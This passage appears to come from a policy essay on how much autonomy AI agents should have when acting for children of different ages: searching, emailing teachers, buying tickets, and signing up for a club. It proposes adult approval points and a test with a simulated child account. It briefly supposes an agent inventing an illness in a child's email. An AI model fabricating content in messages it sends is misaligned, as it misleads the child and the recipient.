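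| Buying a ticket | Agent shows the options, and an adult buys (judgement) | Agent fills the basket, and an adult pays (judgement) | Agent buys within an agreed budget once the child confirms the date and total price (judgement) |

Finding information is less safe than it looks, even though nothing leaves the house, because a child can correct a false belief only if she discovers the error, and often she can't. In the memory game with reminders, younger children recognised difficulty but didn't act on it, so a 7-year-old may not take extra care over an important answer, while an 11-year-old might if the agent suggested it. The middle-school girls accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong answers, so an 11-year-old might need that suggestion. None of this shows that a list of approved sites or a prompt to check would work.

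Search limits also need a stronger justification than spending limits. The UN bodies that signed the ITU statement want any restriction on a child's freedom of expression and information to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. A 15-year-old may need to read about contraception or parental violence, so she has the widest freedom in the table for searches, even though researchers know little about how well children her age catch errors.

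An 11-year-old is well placed to check an email to her teacher before an agent sends it, which matters because emails can't be reliably unsent. She knows why her homework is late and will probably notice if the agent has invented an illness. The teacher also knows her and can ask what she meant. But she can't judge who is reading an email to a stranger, so the agent should get an adult's approval before sending one when she is 11, and perhaps before sending a first message when she is 15.

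Buying a ticket can be easier to undo than sending an email, because the seller may offer a refund and the law often lets a minor cancel. But a refund doesn't help much if the girl finds out at the cinema that her ticket was for yesterday. If she is buying for four friends, they lose their evening too. Price also matters more than the table shows. An 11-year-old with $15 on a prepaid card could reasonably buy her own cinema ticket, while a 15-year-old probably shouldn't buy a $300 festival pass without asking anyone.

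The climbing-club errand combines several tasks, so the agent needs different limits at different steps. It could compare clubs freely and fill in the form, and the 12-year-old could check the details she knows. Her mother would then approve the message to the organiser, because it gives a stranger the girl's address and nobody can take it back. This is the only step that needs an adult's decision, and it is where the mother's knowledge helps most.

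These limits should also change as agents improve. The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD*, an opinion article against banning minors from AI, cites a child-safety benchmark called KORA, on which ChatGPT's score rose from 37% for a model released in May 2024 to 71% for one released in March 2026. If an agent makes half as many mistakes, each check prevents half as much loss, and checking a cheap ticket may no longer be worth the trouble. Sending a child's address to the wrong person would still do just as much harm, so the check before sharing an address should be among the last removed.

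An agent that scores better at handling conversations isn't necessarily safer with a child's email or money. Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people at a policy meeting in April suggested requiring safety tests before young people can use AI products. To test an agent, testers could set up an account for a simulated 11-year-old, ask the agent to sign her up for a club, and record whether it stopped before sending her address.
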